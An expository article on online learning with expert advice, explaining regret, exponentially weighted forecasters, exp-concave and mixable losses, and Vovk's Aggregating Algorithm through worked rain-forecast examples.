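# Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm, mixable losses, and the conversion of online guarantees into batch rates

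## What is prediction with expert advice, and how does it differ from learning from a fixed sample?

In prediction with expert advice, a learner makes a sequence of predictions and can consult a panel of experts before each one. It aims to do nearly as well over the whole sequence as whichever expert turns out to be best. The framework dates from the late 1980s, and Vladimir Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm of 1990 is one of its central methods. In statistical learning, the learner instead starts with a fixed sample of examples, all from the same source, and must use it to build a single predictor for later use. Online-to-batch conversion links the two frameworks by running a sequential method once through a random sample.

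An expert can be anything that issues predictions. Vovk and Zhdanov (2009), in *Prediction With Expert Advice For The Brier Game*, used eight bookmakers as experts on 8,999 English football league matches, converting their betting odds into probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. In *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026), the experts may be different model architectures or pre-trained models. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, use whole Bayesian updating procedures, each with its own settings. An expert may be a fixed formula or may itself learn over the rounds, and the learner never needs to know how it works.

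### The online protocol

Let there be N experts and T rounds. Each round t has four steps, in the order that Vovk and Zhdanov give:

1. Every expert i announces a prediction fᵢₜ.
2. The learner, having seen all N predictions, announces its own prediction pₜ.
3. The outcome yₜ appears.
4. The learner incurs the loss ℓ(pₜ, yₜ) and each expert the loss ℓ(fᵢₜ, yₜ), and everyone's running total goes up accordingly.

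The loss function ℓ measures how bad a prediction was once the outcome is known. For a numerical prediction p and outcome y, the usual choice is the square loss, (p − y)². For a probability forecast, it may be the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecast of a 30% chance of rain has a logarithmic loss of −ln 0.3, about 1.2, if it rains. Vovk and Zhdanov study the Brier loss, which adds up squared errors over all possible outcomes. With three outcomes and a forecast of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the Brier loss when the first outcome occurs is (1/2)² + (1/4)² + (1/4)² = 3/8.

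Suppose three forecasters, A, B and C, state the probability of rain on each of five days. The outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, and the loss is the square loss. The learner predicts the unweighted average of the three forecasts. Losses are in brackets.

| Day | Outcome | A | B | C | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | 0.6 (0.16) | 0.5 (0.25) | 1.0 (0.00) | 0.7 (0.09) |
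| 2 | dry | 0.3 (0.09) | 0.5 (0.25) | 0.7 (0.49) | 0.5 (0.25) |
| 3 | rain | 0.6 (0.16) | 0.5 (0.25) | 1.0 (0.00) | 0.7 (0.09) |
| 4 | rain | 0.9 (0.01) | 0.5 (0.25) | 1.0 (0.00) | 0.8 (0.04) |
| 5 | dry | 0.2 (0.04) | 0.5 (0.25) | 0.2 (0.04) | 0.3 (0.09) |
| Total loss | | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

A finishes with the smallest total, although C was ahead after the first day and had a perfect forecast on three days out of five. One confident mistake on day 2 accounts for nearly all of C's loss. The learner's regret is its own total minus that of the best expert, 0.56 − 0.46 = 0.10. In general, with both sums running over all T rounds,

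Regret = Σ ℓ(pₜ, yₜ) − minᵢ Σ ℓ(fᵢₜ, yₜ).

The minimum is outside the sum, so the benchmark is the single expert that does best over the whole run, chosen in hindsight. Switching each day to that day's best forecaster would give a lower total (0.13 in this example), but that is a much harder standard to meet. Some of the literature compares the learner with changing sequences of experts, but the benchmark here is always a single expert.

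The definition does not specify how the outcomes arise. They may follow a stable pattern, drift over time, or come from an opponent who knows the learner's algorithm and wants it to fail. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) describes a version of the protocol in which the environment fixes the outcome at the start of each round and reveals it at the end. This gives little protection to a learner that does not randomise, because an opponent who knows the algorithm can work out its prediction in advance. A regret bound in this framework therefore holds for every possible sequence of outcomes.

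The learner is measured against the experts because, when outcomes are arbitrary, no useful guarantee can be given for its total loss alone. As Foster and Rakhlin (2023) point out in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, an opponent can make everybody's losses large. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces regret through a guessing game. In each round, a player guesses a number between 0 and 1 and incurs a loss equal to the squared distance to the true number. If the true numbers came independently from one distribution with variance σ², a player who knew that distribution would guess its mean every time and have an expected total loss of σ²T over T rounds. The natural measure of a player who does not know the distribution is the excess over that amount. Orabona then drops the assumption of a distribution and defines regret as the player's excess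 loss over the best constant guess in hindsight.

Regret is an older idea than prediction with expert advice. Orabona traces it to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, who called the quantity "loss" and disliked the word "regret" as too emotional. Regret measures a learner only relative to the experts, so a learner with zero regret still predicts badly if all the experts do.

If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss per round approaches the best expert's. Average regret per round is of order 1/√T when total regret is of order √T, and at most of order 1/T when total regret stays below a constant. Over 10,000 rounds, a total regret of 100 averages 0.01 per round and a total regret of 1 averages 0.0001.

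### Learning from a fixed sample

In the batch problem, the learner receives n examples all at once. Each is a pair (x, y), where x might be a set of radar readings and y the weather that followed. The examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The learner must use them to produce a predictor, a function that takes an x and returns a prediction of y.

The risk of a predictor f is its expected loss on a new example from the same distribution, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]. Since some distributions are noisier than others, risk on its own has no natural zero. Kanade, Rebeschini and Vaškevičius (2022), in *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition*, follow the usual practice of fixing a reference class G of predictors and subtracting the smallest risk in it:

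Excess risk of f = R(f) − min R(g) over all g in G.

The reference class G plays the same role as the panel of experts, and when G is finite, its N members can serve as the experts directly. Some such restriction is unavoidable because, as Foster and Rakhlin note, without one the number of examples a learner needs grows with the number of possible values of x. In the well-specified, or realizable, case, G contains the true relationship between x and y. Most of what follows concerns the agnostic case, which does not assume this and requires the learner only to predict nearly as well as the best member of G.

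The standard method is empirical risk minimisation, which computes the average loss of every member of G on the sample and outputs the member with the smallest average. In the weather example, with the five days as the sample and A, B and C as the class, it would output A. Empirical risk minimisation is close to the only algorithm in statistical learning, and Foster and Rakhlin describe the theory as largely the study of how well it performs.

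The same method can fail completely in the online problem. Suppose one expert always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and each mistake has a loss of 1. The learner copies the expert with fewer mistakes so far and breaks ties in favour of 0. The outcomes alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. In round 1 the experts are tied, so the learner predicts 0 and is wrong. In round 2 the expert that predicts 1 is ahead, so the learner predicts 1 and is wrong again. The experts are then tied, and the pattern repeats. After 100 rounds the learner has made 100 mistakes and each expert has made 50, so the learner's regret is 50. Foster and Rakhlin use this sequence to show that a good batch method need not be a good online one. If the outcomes were tosses of a fair coin, the learner would have the same expected loss as either expert, because every prediction would be wrong half the time.

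The two problems also differ in what the learner produces. A batch learner trains first and produces one predictor, which is then tested. An online learner produces a sequence of predictors, one per round, and each is tested on an example the learner has not yet seen. For this reason, Orabona says that "overfitting" has no meaning online, and that tuning parameters on validation data makes no sense when there is only one stream and no second run.

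Online guarantees make no assumptions about the data, yet they are often not much weaker than statistical ones. *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality* (2009) quotes Vovk's observation that, for some important problems, the worst-case bounds are barely worse than average-case bounds for outcomes from certain random sources. This closeness makes it attractive to derive a batch guarantee from an online one.

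### Convexity, and predictors outside the class

The learner in the weather example averaged its experts, as do nearly all the methods below. Averaging works because of convexity. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, like a string pulled tight between two points on the inside of a bowl. Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of points, so the value of a convex function at an average of points is at most the average of its values at those points.

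The square loss is convex in the prediction, so Jensen's inequality applies, as day 1 of the example illustrates. The three experts' losses that day were 0.16, 0.25 and 0.00, which average about 0.137, while the loss of their average forecast was 0.09. Over all five days the experts' total losses average about 0.75, and the learner's total is 0.56. Jensen's inequality guarantees only that the learner beats this average, which B's poor record pulls up, and not that it comes near the best expert. The learner must weight the experts by their records to get that guarantee, for instance with [exponential weights](#), which shrink an expert's influence as its losses grow.

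On day 1 the learner announced 0.7, a forecast that none of the three experts had made. Learning theory calls such a learner improper, meaning that it may output anything, including a mixture of members of the reference class. A proper learner, such as empirical risk minimisation, always outputs a member of the class. Averaging is improper whenever the class lacks some mixture of its members, as every finite class of two or more distinct predictors does.

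The benefit of improper learning depends on the problem. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026), which credits the idea of improper learning to Pitt and Valiant (1988), considers binary classification in the realizable case, with a learner that chooses its own queries. In that setting, a proper learner can match the exponential convergence of any improper one. By contrast, Kanade and colleagues report that only improper procedures can reach the best possible rate when the goal is to do as well as the best of finitely many predictors, without assuming that any of them is right.

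An improper learner can do better than its benchmark. Averaging A's and C's forecasts on each of the five days gives 0.8, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.2. The total loss is about 0.37, below A's 0.46, because the two forecasters' errors partly cancel. An improper learner's excess risk can likewise be negative, while a proper learner's cannot, because no member of the class has lower risk than the best member.

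### Rates, and two kinds of guarantee

Learning theorists classify batch guarantees by how fast the excess risk shrinks as the sample size n grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a slow rate is of order 1/√n and a fast rate is of order 1/n. At n = 10,000, the slow rate gives 0.01 and the fast rate gives 0.0001, which the slow rate would need 100 million examples to reach. Halving the excess risk takes four times as much data at the slow rate and twice as much at the fast rate.

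For a class of N predictors, the typical rates are √(ln N / n) and ln N / n, up to constants. With N = 1,000 and n = 10,000, these are about 0.026 and 0.0007. Both depend on N only through its logarithm, so a learner can consider many predictors without increasing them much.

The slow rate comes from sampling error. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the average of 10,000 independent losses can easily miss its expected value by something like 0.01, and a learner that compares predictors by such averages will make errors of that order. A learner can do better only if the problem has helpful structure. One kind is a loss with enough curvature, such as the square loss. Another, identified by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974, is a class with a member that predicts perfectly. *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* (van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues, 2015) also studies conditions that give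 intermediate rates, such as n to the power −3/4, which is 0.001 at n = 10,000. The paper defines the rate by the worst distribution under consideration, so that an easy data source does not make an algorithm look fast.

Excess risk depends on the sample the learner happens to receive. As Mey (2020) points out in *A Note on High-Probability versus In-Expectation Guarantees of Generalization Bounds*, nobody can build a reliable predictor from a sample that misrepresents its source. Guarantees usually allow for this in one of two ways. An in-expectation bound limits the average excess risk over all the samples the learner might have drawn. A high-probability bound limits the excess risk itself on all but a fraction δ of samples, and the limit rises as δ gets smaller.

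A high-probability bound implies a bound on the expected excess risk. If the excess risk is at most ε on all but a fraction δ of samples and never exceeds B, its average is at most ε + (B − ε)δ. Conversely, when excess risk cannot be negative, Markov's inequality turns an expected bound of γ into a bound of γ/δ that holds on all but a fraction δ of samples. For example, an expected excess risk of 0.0001 becomes at most 0.01 on 99% of samples. This bound is weak for small δ because it grows like 1/δ, while good high-probability bounds grow only like ln(1/δ). Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies 1/δ by 100 but ln(1/δ) by only 2.

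Even this exchange is unavailable for improper learners. Mey's derivation assumes a non-negative excess risk, which holds in Mey's setting because the learner picks from the class. van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi (2023), in *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors*, warn that an improper learner's negative excess risk on some samples can offset positive excess risk on others. Suppose a learner's excess risk is −0.01 on nine samples out of ten and +0.09 on the tenth. Its expected excess risk is zero, but the tenth sample still yields a predictor whose risk is 0.09 higher than that of the best in the class.

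## What does weighting experts by their past losses guarantee?

The exponentially weighted forecaster moves weight towards the experts with small past losses, using one multiplication per expert per round. After T rounds, its regret is at most of order √T for any bounded convex loss. For some curved losses, such as the square loss, the regret stays below a constant for any number of rounds.

### From majority votes to exponential weights

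The method grew out of a simpler problem, in which experts and learner answer yes or no and the loss is the number of mistakes. If one of the N experts never errs, the learner can use the halving algorithm, which follows the majority and discards every expert that gets a round wrong. Each of the learner's mistakes removes at least half of the remaining experts, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or four with 16 experts. The algorithm fails when no expert is perfect, because it eventually discards them all.

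Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, replaced the discarding with a discount. Every expert starts with weight 1, and the learner gives the answer with the larger total weight behind it. When that answer is wrong, the learner multiplies the weight of every expert that gave it by a fixed factor β between 0 and 1. At least half of the total weight was on the wrong answer, so each mistake leaves at most (1 + β)/2 of the total. An expert that has made m mistakes still has a weight of at least β to the power m. Together these facts limit the learner's mistakes to

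(ln N + m ln(1/β)) / ln(2/(1 + β)).

With 16 experts, β = 1/2 and a best expert that makes m = 10 mistakes, the learner makes at most 33. Moving β towards 1 brings the multiplier of m down towards 2, but no deterministic yes-or-no learner can guarantee a multiplier below 2. An opponent who can predict the learner's answers can make every one of them wrong, while if one expert always says yes and another always says no, one of them is right at least half the time. Littlestone and Warmuth avoided this limit by letting the learner predict a weighted average p between 0 and 1 and measuring its error by the absolute loss |p − y|, which brings the multiplier towards 1 as β approaches 1.

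Meanwhile, Vovk's *Aggregating Strategies* (1990) gave a construction for general losses that includes the weighted majority algorithm and Bayes' rule as special cases. Bubeck's *Introduction to Online Optimization* (2011) credits the forecaster below to both works.

### The forecaster, with numbers

The exponentially weighted forecaster has one parameter, the learning rate η > 0, and works as follows:

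1. Before the first round, give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, predict the average of the experts' predictions, each weighted by its share of the total weight.
3. Once the outcome is known, multiply each expert's weight by exp(−η × its loss in that round).

After t rounds, expert i has the weight wᵢ(t) = exp(−η Lᵢ(t)), where Lᵢ(t) is its total loss so far. The factor exp(−η) corresponds to Littlestone and Warmuth's β. If one expert's total loss exceeds another's by d, its weight is exp(−ηd) times the other's. At η = 0 the learner predicts the plain average of the experts' predictions, and as η grows without limit its prediction approaches that of the expert with the smallest total loss.

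The three rain forecasters from the previous section show the weights moving. With the square loss and η = 2, a high rate that makes the changes easy to see, the first three days go like this:

| Day | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Learner's forecast | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rain) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.700 | 0.090 |
| 2 (dry) | 0.311 | 0.260 | 0.429 | 0.523 | 0.274 |
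| 3 (rain) | 0.449 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.684 | 0.100 |

C's perfect forecast on day 1 raises its share to 0.429, but C then makes a bad mistake on day 2, so the learner does slightly worse that day than the unweighted average, whose loss was 0.25. The learner then cuts C's share to 0.278, which leaves A with the largest share. Over the five days, the learner's total loss is about 0.545 and its regret about 0.085, compared with 0.56 and 0.10 for the unweighted average. Five rounds are too few for the weights to make much difference.

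Other rules also favour experts with good records. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) analyses a rule that weights each expert by a power of the learner's regret towards it. With 16 experts and 10,000 rounds, weights proportional to the regret itself give a regret bound of 400, and a well-chosen power lowers it to about 350. Exponential weights give about 118. They are also simpler to maintain, since they depend only on the experts' losses and not on the learner's past predictions.

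### The bound for any convex loss between 0 and 1

The proof tracks the total weight W(t), the sum of all the wᵢ(t), which starts at W(0) = N. W(t) must fall whenever the learner does badly, but it can fall far only if every expert does badly. Combining these two facts gives the regret bound.

The first step is a lower limit on the final total. Let L* be the total loss of the best expert over all T rounds. That expert alone contributes exp(−ηL*) to W(T), so

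ln(W(T)/W(0)) ≥ −ηL* − ln N.

The second step bounds the change in W over one round. The ratio W(t)/W(t−1) is the average of exp(−η × loss) over the experts, weighted by their shares. This equals the expected value of exp(−ηX), where X is the loss in that round of an expert picked at random with probability equal to its share.

Hoeffding's lemma controls expectations of this kind. If X always lies between a and b, then for any number s,

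ln E[exp(sX)] ≤ s E[X] + s²(b − a)²/8.

Losses here lie between 0 and 1, so setting s = −η gives

ln(W(t)/W(t−1)) ≤ −η E[X] + η²/8.

The term η²/8 accounts for disagreement among the experts. Suppose half the weight is on experts with loss 0 and half on experts with loss 1, and η = 0.1. The average of exp(−ηX) is about 0.95242, whose logarithm is −0.04875, while −η E[X] is −0.05. The gap is 0.00125, almost exactly η²/8, so the lemma's bound is nearly tight in this case.

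The learner's own loss enters through convexity. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the average prediction is at most the average loss E[X], and therefore

ln(W(t)/W(t−1)) ≤ −η ℓ(pₜ, yₜ) + η²/8.

Adding this up over all T rounds shows that ln(W(T)/W(0)) is at most −η times the learner's total loss, plus η²T/8. Combining this with the lower limit and dividing by η gives

Regret ≤ ln N/η + ηT/8.

At no point does the argument assume anything about how the outcomes arise or where the experts' predictions come from.

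### Choosing the learning rate

The two terms of the bound pull in opposite directions. A low rate makes the learner slow to abandon bad experts, and a high rate makes it overreact to a few rounds of luck. For N = 16 and T = 10,000:

| η | ln N/η | ηT/8 | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 277.3 | 12.5 | 289.8 |
| 0.047 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 117.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 625.0 | 630.5 |

The sum is smallest when the terms are equal, which happens at η = √(8 ln N / T). The bound is then

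Regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

At the best rate in the table, 0.047, one expert must fall about 15 units of loss behind another before its weight is half as large. Changing the weights gradually protects the learner from the alternating outcomes that gave the leader-copying method in the previous section a regret of 50 over 100 rounds. On the same sequence, under the absolute loss, exponential weights with η = 0.235 keep the prediction between 0.5 and 0.56 and have a regret of about 2.9.

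No algorithm can improve on √(T ln N / 2) for convex losses in general. Bubeck proves this with an example in which a separate fair coin toss sets each expert's loss in each round to 0 or 1, and the learner's loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses. The learner's expected total loss is T/2 whatever it does, but for large N and T the luckiest expert's total is lower by about √(T ln N / 2). With 16 experts and 10,000 rounds, the luckiest expert's total is about 88 below 5,000 on average, so the guarantee of 118 is already fairly close to the limit.

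The best learning rate depends on T, which the learner may not know. The doubling trick handles this by restarting the algorithm in periods of increasing length and retuning η for each. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that this multiplies the bound by about 3.41, which would raise it from 118 to about 402 in the running example. Lowering the rate gradually works better. Bubeck sets η = 2√(ln N / t) in round t and obtains a bound of √(T ln N) for every T at once, which is about 167 in the same example.

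Regret can also be much smaller when the best expert has a small total loss L*. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi replace Hoeffding's lemma with an inequality suited to small losses and get a bound of √(2L* ln N) + ln N for a learner that knows L* in advance and tunes η to it. If the best of 16 experts has a total loss of 100, the bound is about 26 for any number of rounds. If the best expert has no loss, the bound is ln 16, about 2.8. This improvement depends on the data and disappears when L* grows in proportion to T.

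### Exp-concave losses and constant regret

For some losses the term ηT/8 can be removed, whatever the data. The proof above used convexity only to show that the loss of the averaged prediction is at most the weighted average of the experts' losses. When the loss is strongly curved, it is lower than that average by enough to offset the extra loss from the experts' disagreement, which ηT/8 bounds.

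A loss is η-exp-concave if exp(−η ℓ(p, y)) is a concave function of the prediction p for every outcome y. A concave function is a convex one turned upside down, so its value at an average of points is at least the average of its values. If the experts have shares q₁, ..., q_N of the total weight, exp-concavity therefore means that

exp(−η ℓ(pₜ, yₜ)) ≥ Σ qᵢ exp(−η ℓ(fᵢₜ, yₜ)),

where pₜ is the weighted average prediction. The right-hand side is exactly W(t)/W(t−1). Taking logarithms gives

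ln(W(t)/W(t−1)) ≤ −η ℓ(pₜ, yₜ),

which is the earlier inequality without η²/8. As Bubeck points out, one application of Jensen's inequality, to exp(−η × loss), has taken the place of Hoeffding's lemma followed by Jensen's inequality. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and it ends with

Regret ≤ ln N/η for every T.

The losses no longer have to lie between 0 and 1, since only Hoeffding's lemma required that. The learner also doesn't need to know T. Its best learning rate is the largest η for which the loss is exp-concave, because a smaller η makes (ln N)/η larger.

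For the square loss, this largest η follows from a short calculation. As a function of p, exp(−η(p − y)²) is a bell curve centred on y, which is concave near its peak and convex in its tails. Its second derivative is

exp(−η(p − y)²) × (4η²(p − y)² − 2η),

and this is at most zero exactly when (p − y)² ≤ 1/(2η). If predictions and outcomes both lie in [0, 1], the squared distance can be as large as 1, so the condition is η ≤ 1/2. The regret is then at most 2 ln N.

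For 16 experts this bound is about 5.5, compared with 118 for the general bound at T = 10,000, so the average regret per round is at most 0.00055 instead of 0.012. After a million rounds the general bound is 1,177, while this one is still 5.5. The general bound is smaller only in runs of fewer than 8 ln N rounds, or about 22 here. The improvement also depends on using the higher rate. A learner that predicts under the square loss with the lower rate η = 0.047 is guaranteed only that its regret is at most 58.9.

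The argument needs this curvature. Suppose half the weight is on an expert that predicts 0 and half on one that predicts 1, the outcome is 1, and η = 1/2. The average of exp(−η × loss) over the experts is about 0.803 under both the square loss and the absolute loss, and the learner's own value must be at least that high. If the learner predicts 0.5, its square loss is 0.25 and exp(−0.125) is about 0.882, which is high enough. Its absolute loss is 0.5 and exp(−0.25) is about 0.779, which is too low. Changing η doesn't fix this, because exp(−η|p − y|) is convex in p on either side of y. The problem lies in the loss itself, since *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions* (Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth, 1998) shows that under the absolute loss every algorithm's worst-case regret must grow like √T.

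The constant also depends on the scale of the problem. In *Integral Mixability*, Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2019) give a rate of 1/(2r²) for the square loss on an interval of length r, so the bound becomes 2r² ln N. For temperature forecasts that range over 20 degrees, the bound is 800 ln N in squared degrees. They also note that the rate can be four times higher if the learner may predict something other than the weighted average, which is the idea behind [mixability](#).

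Liu and Ding (2026), in *Online Evidence-Containment Prediction over Text Spans under Distinct Queries*, apply the bound 2 ln N to a system that searches a document for evidence. The system checks passages one at a time, and before each check the learner states the probability that the passage contains the evidence. If the evidence sits in one fixed place, each possible place determines a yes-or-no label for every passage, and each such labeling can serve as an expert. In the median document of one question-answering dataset, the passages have at most about 90 distinct starting points and 90 distinct end points, so there are at most roughly 8,200 experts and the regret is at most about 18.

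### Logarithmic loss and Bayes' rule

Under the logarithmic loss, exp(−loss) is the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. This is linear in the forecast and therefore concave, so the loss is exp-concave with η = 1. The regret is at most ln N, even though a single loss can be infinitely large.

With η = 1, the learner multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that the expert gave to what happened. An expert's weight after t rounds is therefore the probability it gave to the whole sequence so far. Dividing each weight by the total gives the expert's posterior probability under Bayes' rule, with a uniform prior over which of the N experts is the true source of the outcomes. The learner's prediction is the usual Bayesian average of the experts' forecasts. According to Vovk's *Competitive On-line Linear Regression* (1997), DeSantis and colleagues had analysed how this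 Bayesian scheme performs against the best expert before the weighted majority algorithm appeared.

Because the function is linear, Jensen's inequality holds with equality, and the learner's total loss can be computed exactly. It is minus the logarithm of the average probability that the experts gave to the whole sequence. The rain forecasters gave their five days the following probabilities:

- A: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.181
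- B: 0.5 to the power 5 ≈ 0.031
- C: 1 × 0.3 × 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.240

C is now the best expert, although A was best under the square loss. The three experts' probabilities for the sequence average about 0.151, so the learner's total loss is −ln 0.151, about 1.89. C's is −ln 0.24, about 1.43. The regret is 0.46, well within the bound of ln 3, about 1.10. It would equal ln 3 only if A and B had both given the sequence a probability of zero. The final shares are 0.40 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.53 for C. If C had been certain of rain on day 2, its weight would have dropped to zero and stayed there, but the learner's loss would still have been finite because A and B gave a dry day a positive probability.

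In data compression, logarithmic loss measures the length of an encoded message, as Haussler and colleagues explain. A regret bound of ln 16 corresponds to four bits, the number needed to name one expert out of 16. The learner therefore compresses the sequence nearly as well as someone who knew the best expert beforehand and used four bits at the start to identify it.

A Bayesian would normally justify these weights by supposing that one of the experts describes the true source. The regret bound needs no such belief, and it holds even when every expert is wrong. Jun and Ohn describe how the Bayesian reading extends to other losses and learning rates. At each stage, the exponential weights are the shares that minimise

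(average total loss of the experts under those shares) + (1/η) × (distance from the starting shares),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A small η makes it expensive to move away from the starting shares, and a large one lets the data dominate.

Jun and Ohn's experts are Bayesian procedures, each of which maintains a probability distribution over the parameters of a model. The regret bound depends on how the learner scores them. If it scores each expert by the average loss of its parameters, the bound is of order √(T ln N). If it instead averages exp(−η × loss) over the parameters and converts the result back into a loss, the bound is of order ln N, which does not grow with T. Under logarithmic loss with η = 1, this second score is the loss of the forecast the expert makes by averaging those of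 its parameters.

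## How does the Aggregating Algorithm choose its prediction, and why is its regret constant?

The Aggregating Algorithm weights the experts as the exponentially weighted forecaster does, but it averages their losses rather than their predictions. It computes this average on an exponential scale for each possible outcome, then looks for a single prediction whose loss under each outcome is no higher than the average for that outcome. A loss is mixable if such a prediction always exists, and the learner's regret then stays below a constant for any number of rounds.

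### From the experts' losses to a prediction

*Derandomizing Stochastic Prediction Strategies* (Vovk, 1999) describes how to merge the experts' advice in two steps. Let q₁, ..., q_N be the experts' shares of the total weight at the start of a round, and let f₁, ..., f_N be their predictions.

1. For each possible outcome y, compute the mixture loss G(y) = −(1/η) ln Σ qᵢ exp(−η ℓ(fᵢ, y)).
2. Announce a prediction p such that ℓ(p, y) ≤ G(y) for every y.

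The rule that picks p in the second step is the substitution function. Once the outcome is known, the learner updates the weights in the usual way.

The mixture loss is an average that favours smaller losses, and by Jensen's inequality it never exceeds the ordinary average. For example, if two experts have equal shares and losses of 0 and 1, their ordinary average loss is 0.5, but their mixture loss with η = 2 is about 0.28. The values of G therefore set a strict limit on the loss for each outcome, and they need not be the losses of any real prediction. Vovk calls them a "pseudoprediction".

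Take the square loss with outcomes 0 and 1, and let η = 2. One expert predicts 0 and has a share of 0.9, and the other predicts 1 and has a share of 0.1. The limits are

G(0) = −½ ln(0.9 + 0.1e⁻²) ≈ 0.045,

G(1) = −½ ln(0.9e⁻² + 0.1) ≈ 0.753.

The learner needs a p with p² ≤ G(0) and (1 − p)² ≤ G(1). As Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth, in *Tight Worst-Case Loss Bounds for Predicting with Expert Advice*, point out, any p between 1 − √G(1) and √G(0) will do, which here means any p between 0.132 and 0.213. Vovk and Zhdanov derive an explicit substitution function for the Brier loss. With two outcomes the Brier loss is twice the square loss, and their rule reduces to

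p = ½ + (G(0) − G(1))/2,

which gives 0.146.

| Prediction | Loss if outcome is 0 (limit 0.045) | Loss if outcome is 1 (limit 0.753) | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 (weighted average) | 0.010 | 0.810 | no |
| 0.146 | 0.021 | 0.729 | yes |
| 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.563 | no |

The weighted average, 0.1, is too close to the leading expert's prediction. Raising the prediction to 0.146 adds about 0.01 to the loss if the outcome is 0 and reduces it by about 0.08 if the outcome is 1. At 0.146 the learner's loss is 0.024 below the limit under either outcome, because the rule makes the two margins equal.

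The rule uses only the difference between G(0) and G(1). If the learner leaves the weights unnormalised, both values shift by the same amount, so the prediction doesn't change. Vovk recommends substitution functions with this property because normalising the weights in every round can be computationally difficult.

### Why the regret is constant

A loss is η-mixable if the second step succeeds for all possible shares and expert predictions. It is mixable if it is η-mixable for some η > 0.

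The proof of the regret bound again tracks the total weight W(t), which starts at N. The sum inside the logarithm in the definition of G is the factor by which the total weight shrinks in that round. The mixture loss on the actual outcome yₜ is therefore

Gₜ(yₜ) = (ln W(t−1) − ln W(t))/η.

When these terms are added over T rounds, each intermediate ln W(t) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain:

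Σ Gₜ(yₜ) = (ln N − ln W(T))/η.

As before, W(T) is at least exp(−ηL*), where L* is the best expert's total loss, so the right-hand side is at most L* + ln N/η. Mixability keeps the learner's loss in each round at or below Gₜ(yₜ). *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence* (2021) writes the whole argument as one chain:

learner's total loss ≤ Σ Gₜ(yₜ) ≤ L* + ln N/η.

The regret is therefore at most ln N/η for every T and every sequence of outcomes. Only the first inequality depends on the choice of loss function, since the second is arithmetic.

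The three rain forecasters of the earlier sections had total square losses of 0.46, 1.25 and 0.53. At η = 2, the mixture losses add up to −½ ln of the average of exp(−2 × total loss), which is 0.644. This sum depends only on the forecasters' totals, so the order of the days does not affect it. With the substitution rule above, the Aggregating Algorithm predicts 0.66, 0.52, 0.65, 0.81 and 0.25 and has a total loss of 0.610. Its regret is 0.150, which is below the bound of ½ ln 3, about 0.549.

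The weighted average with the same η had a total loss of only 0.545 on those five days. An algorithm with a stronger guarantee has a smaller bound on its worst-case regret, but it can still have a larger loss on some sequences.

The learner may also start with unequal weights. Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues (2010), in *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice*, state that if expert i starts with a share qᵢ of the weight, the learner's total loss exceeds that expert's by at most ln(1/qᵢ)/η. With 16 experts and η = 2, equal shares give a bound of 1.39 for every expert. Giving half the initial weight to one trusted expert and splitting the rest equally lowers the bound for that expert to 0.35 and raises it for the other 15 to 1.70.

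### Mixable losses and exp-concave losses

If a loss is η-exp-concave, the weighted average prediction meets all the limits, so the loss is also η-mixable. The reverse does not hold, since the square loss on [0, 1] is mixable up to η = 2 but exp-concave only up to η = 1/2. Using the larger η lowers the regret bound from 2 ln N to ½ ln N, or from 5.5 to 1.4 for 16 experts. *Generalized Mixability via Entropic Duality* (2014) describes mixability as a weakening of exp-concavity that requires just enough of the loss to ensure constant regret.

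The improvement also holds with more than two outcomes. *Prediction of Locally Stationary Data Using Expert Advice* (2023) quotes Vovk's result that the square loss on an interval from a to b is mixable for every η up to 2/(b − a)². In the earlier temperature example, this lowers the bound from 800 ln N to 200 ln N.

Vovk and Zhdanov compared the two ways of merging on real forecasts, using the Brier loss. One data set covered 10,087 tennis matches, with four bookmakers as experts. The Aggregating Algorithm's total loss never exceeded that of the best bookmaker so far by more than the guaranteed ln 4, about 1.39. Weighted averaging, run at the lower learning rate that gives its best guarantee, had a largest excess almost twice the Aggregating Algorithm's and above ln 4.

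They then ran weighted averaging at the Aggregating Algorithm's learning rate, and the two methods performed almost identically. On the football matches, the largest excess loss over the best bookmaker was 1.23 for both. On these data, the higher learning rate mattered more than the substitution function. However, weighted averaging has no comparable guarantee at that rate, and the substitution function mainly serves to make the higher rate safe in the worst case.

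Exp-concavity also depends on how the forecasters express their predictions, while mixability does not. If everyone reports r, the square root of the probability of rain, the square loss becomes (r² − y)². When it rains, this loss is not convex for r below about 0.58, so it is not exp-concave for any η. But the learner can choose from the same losses as before, so the new loss is still mixable up to η = 2. Kalnishkan notes in a thesis on online prediction that, in general, relabelling the predictions does not change how the Aggregating Algorithm works.

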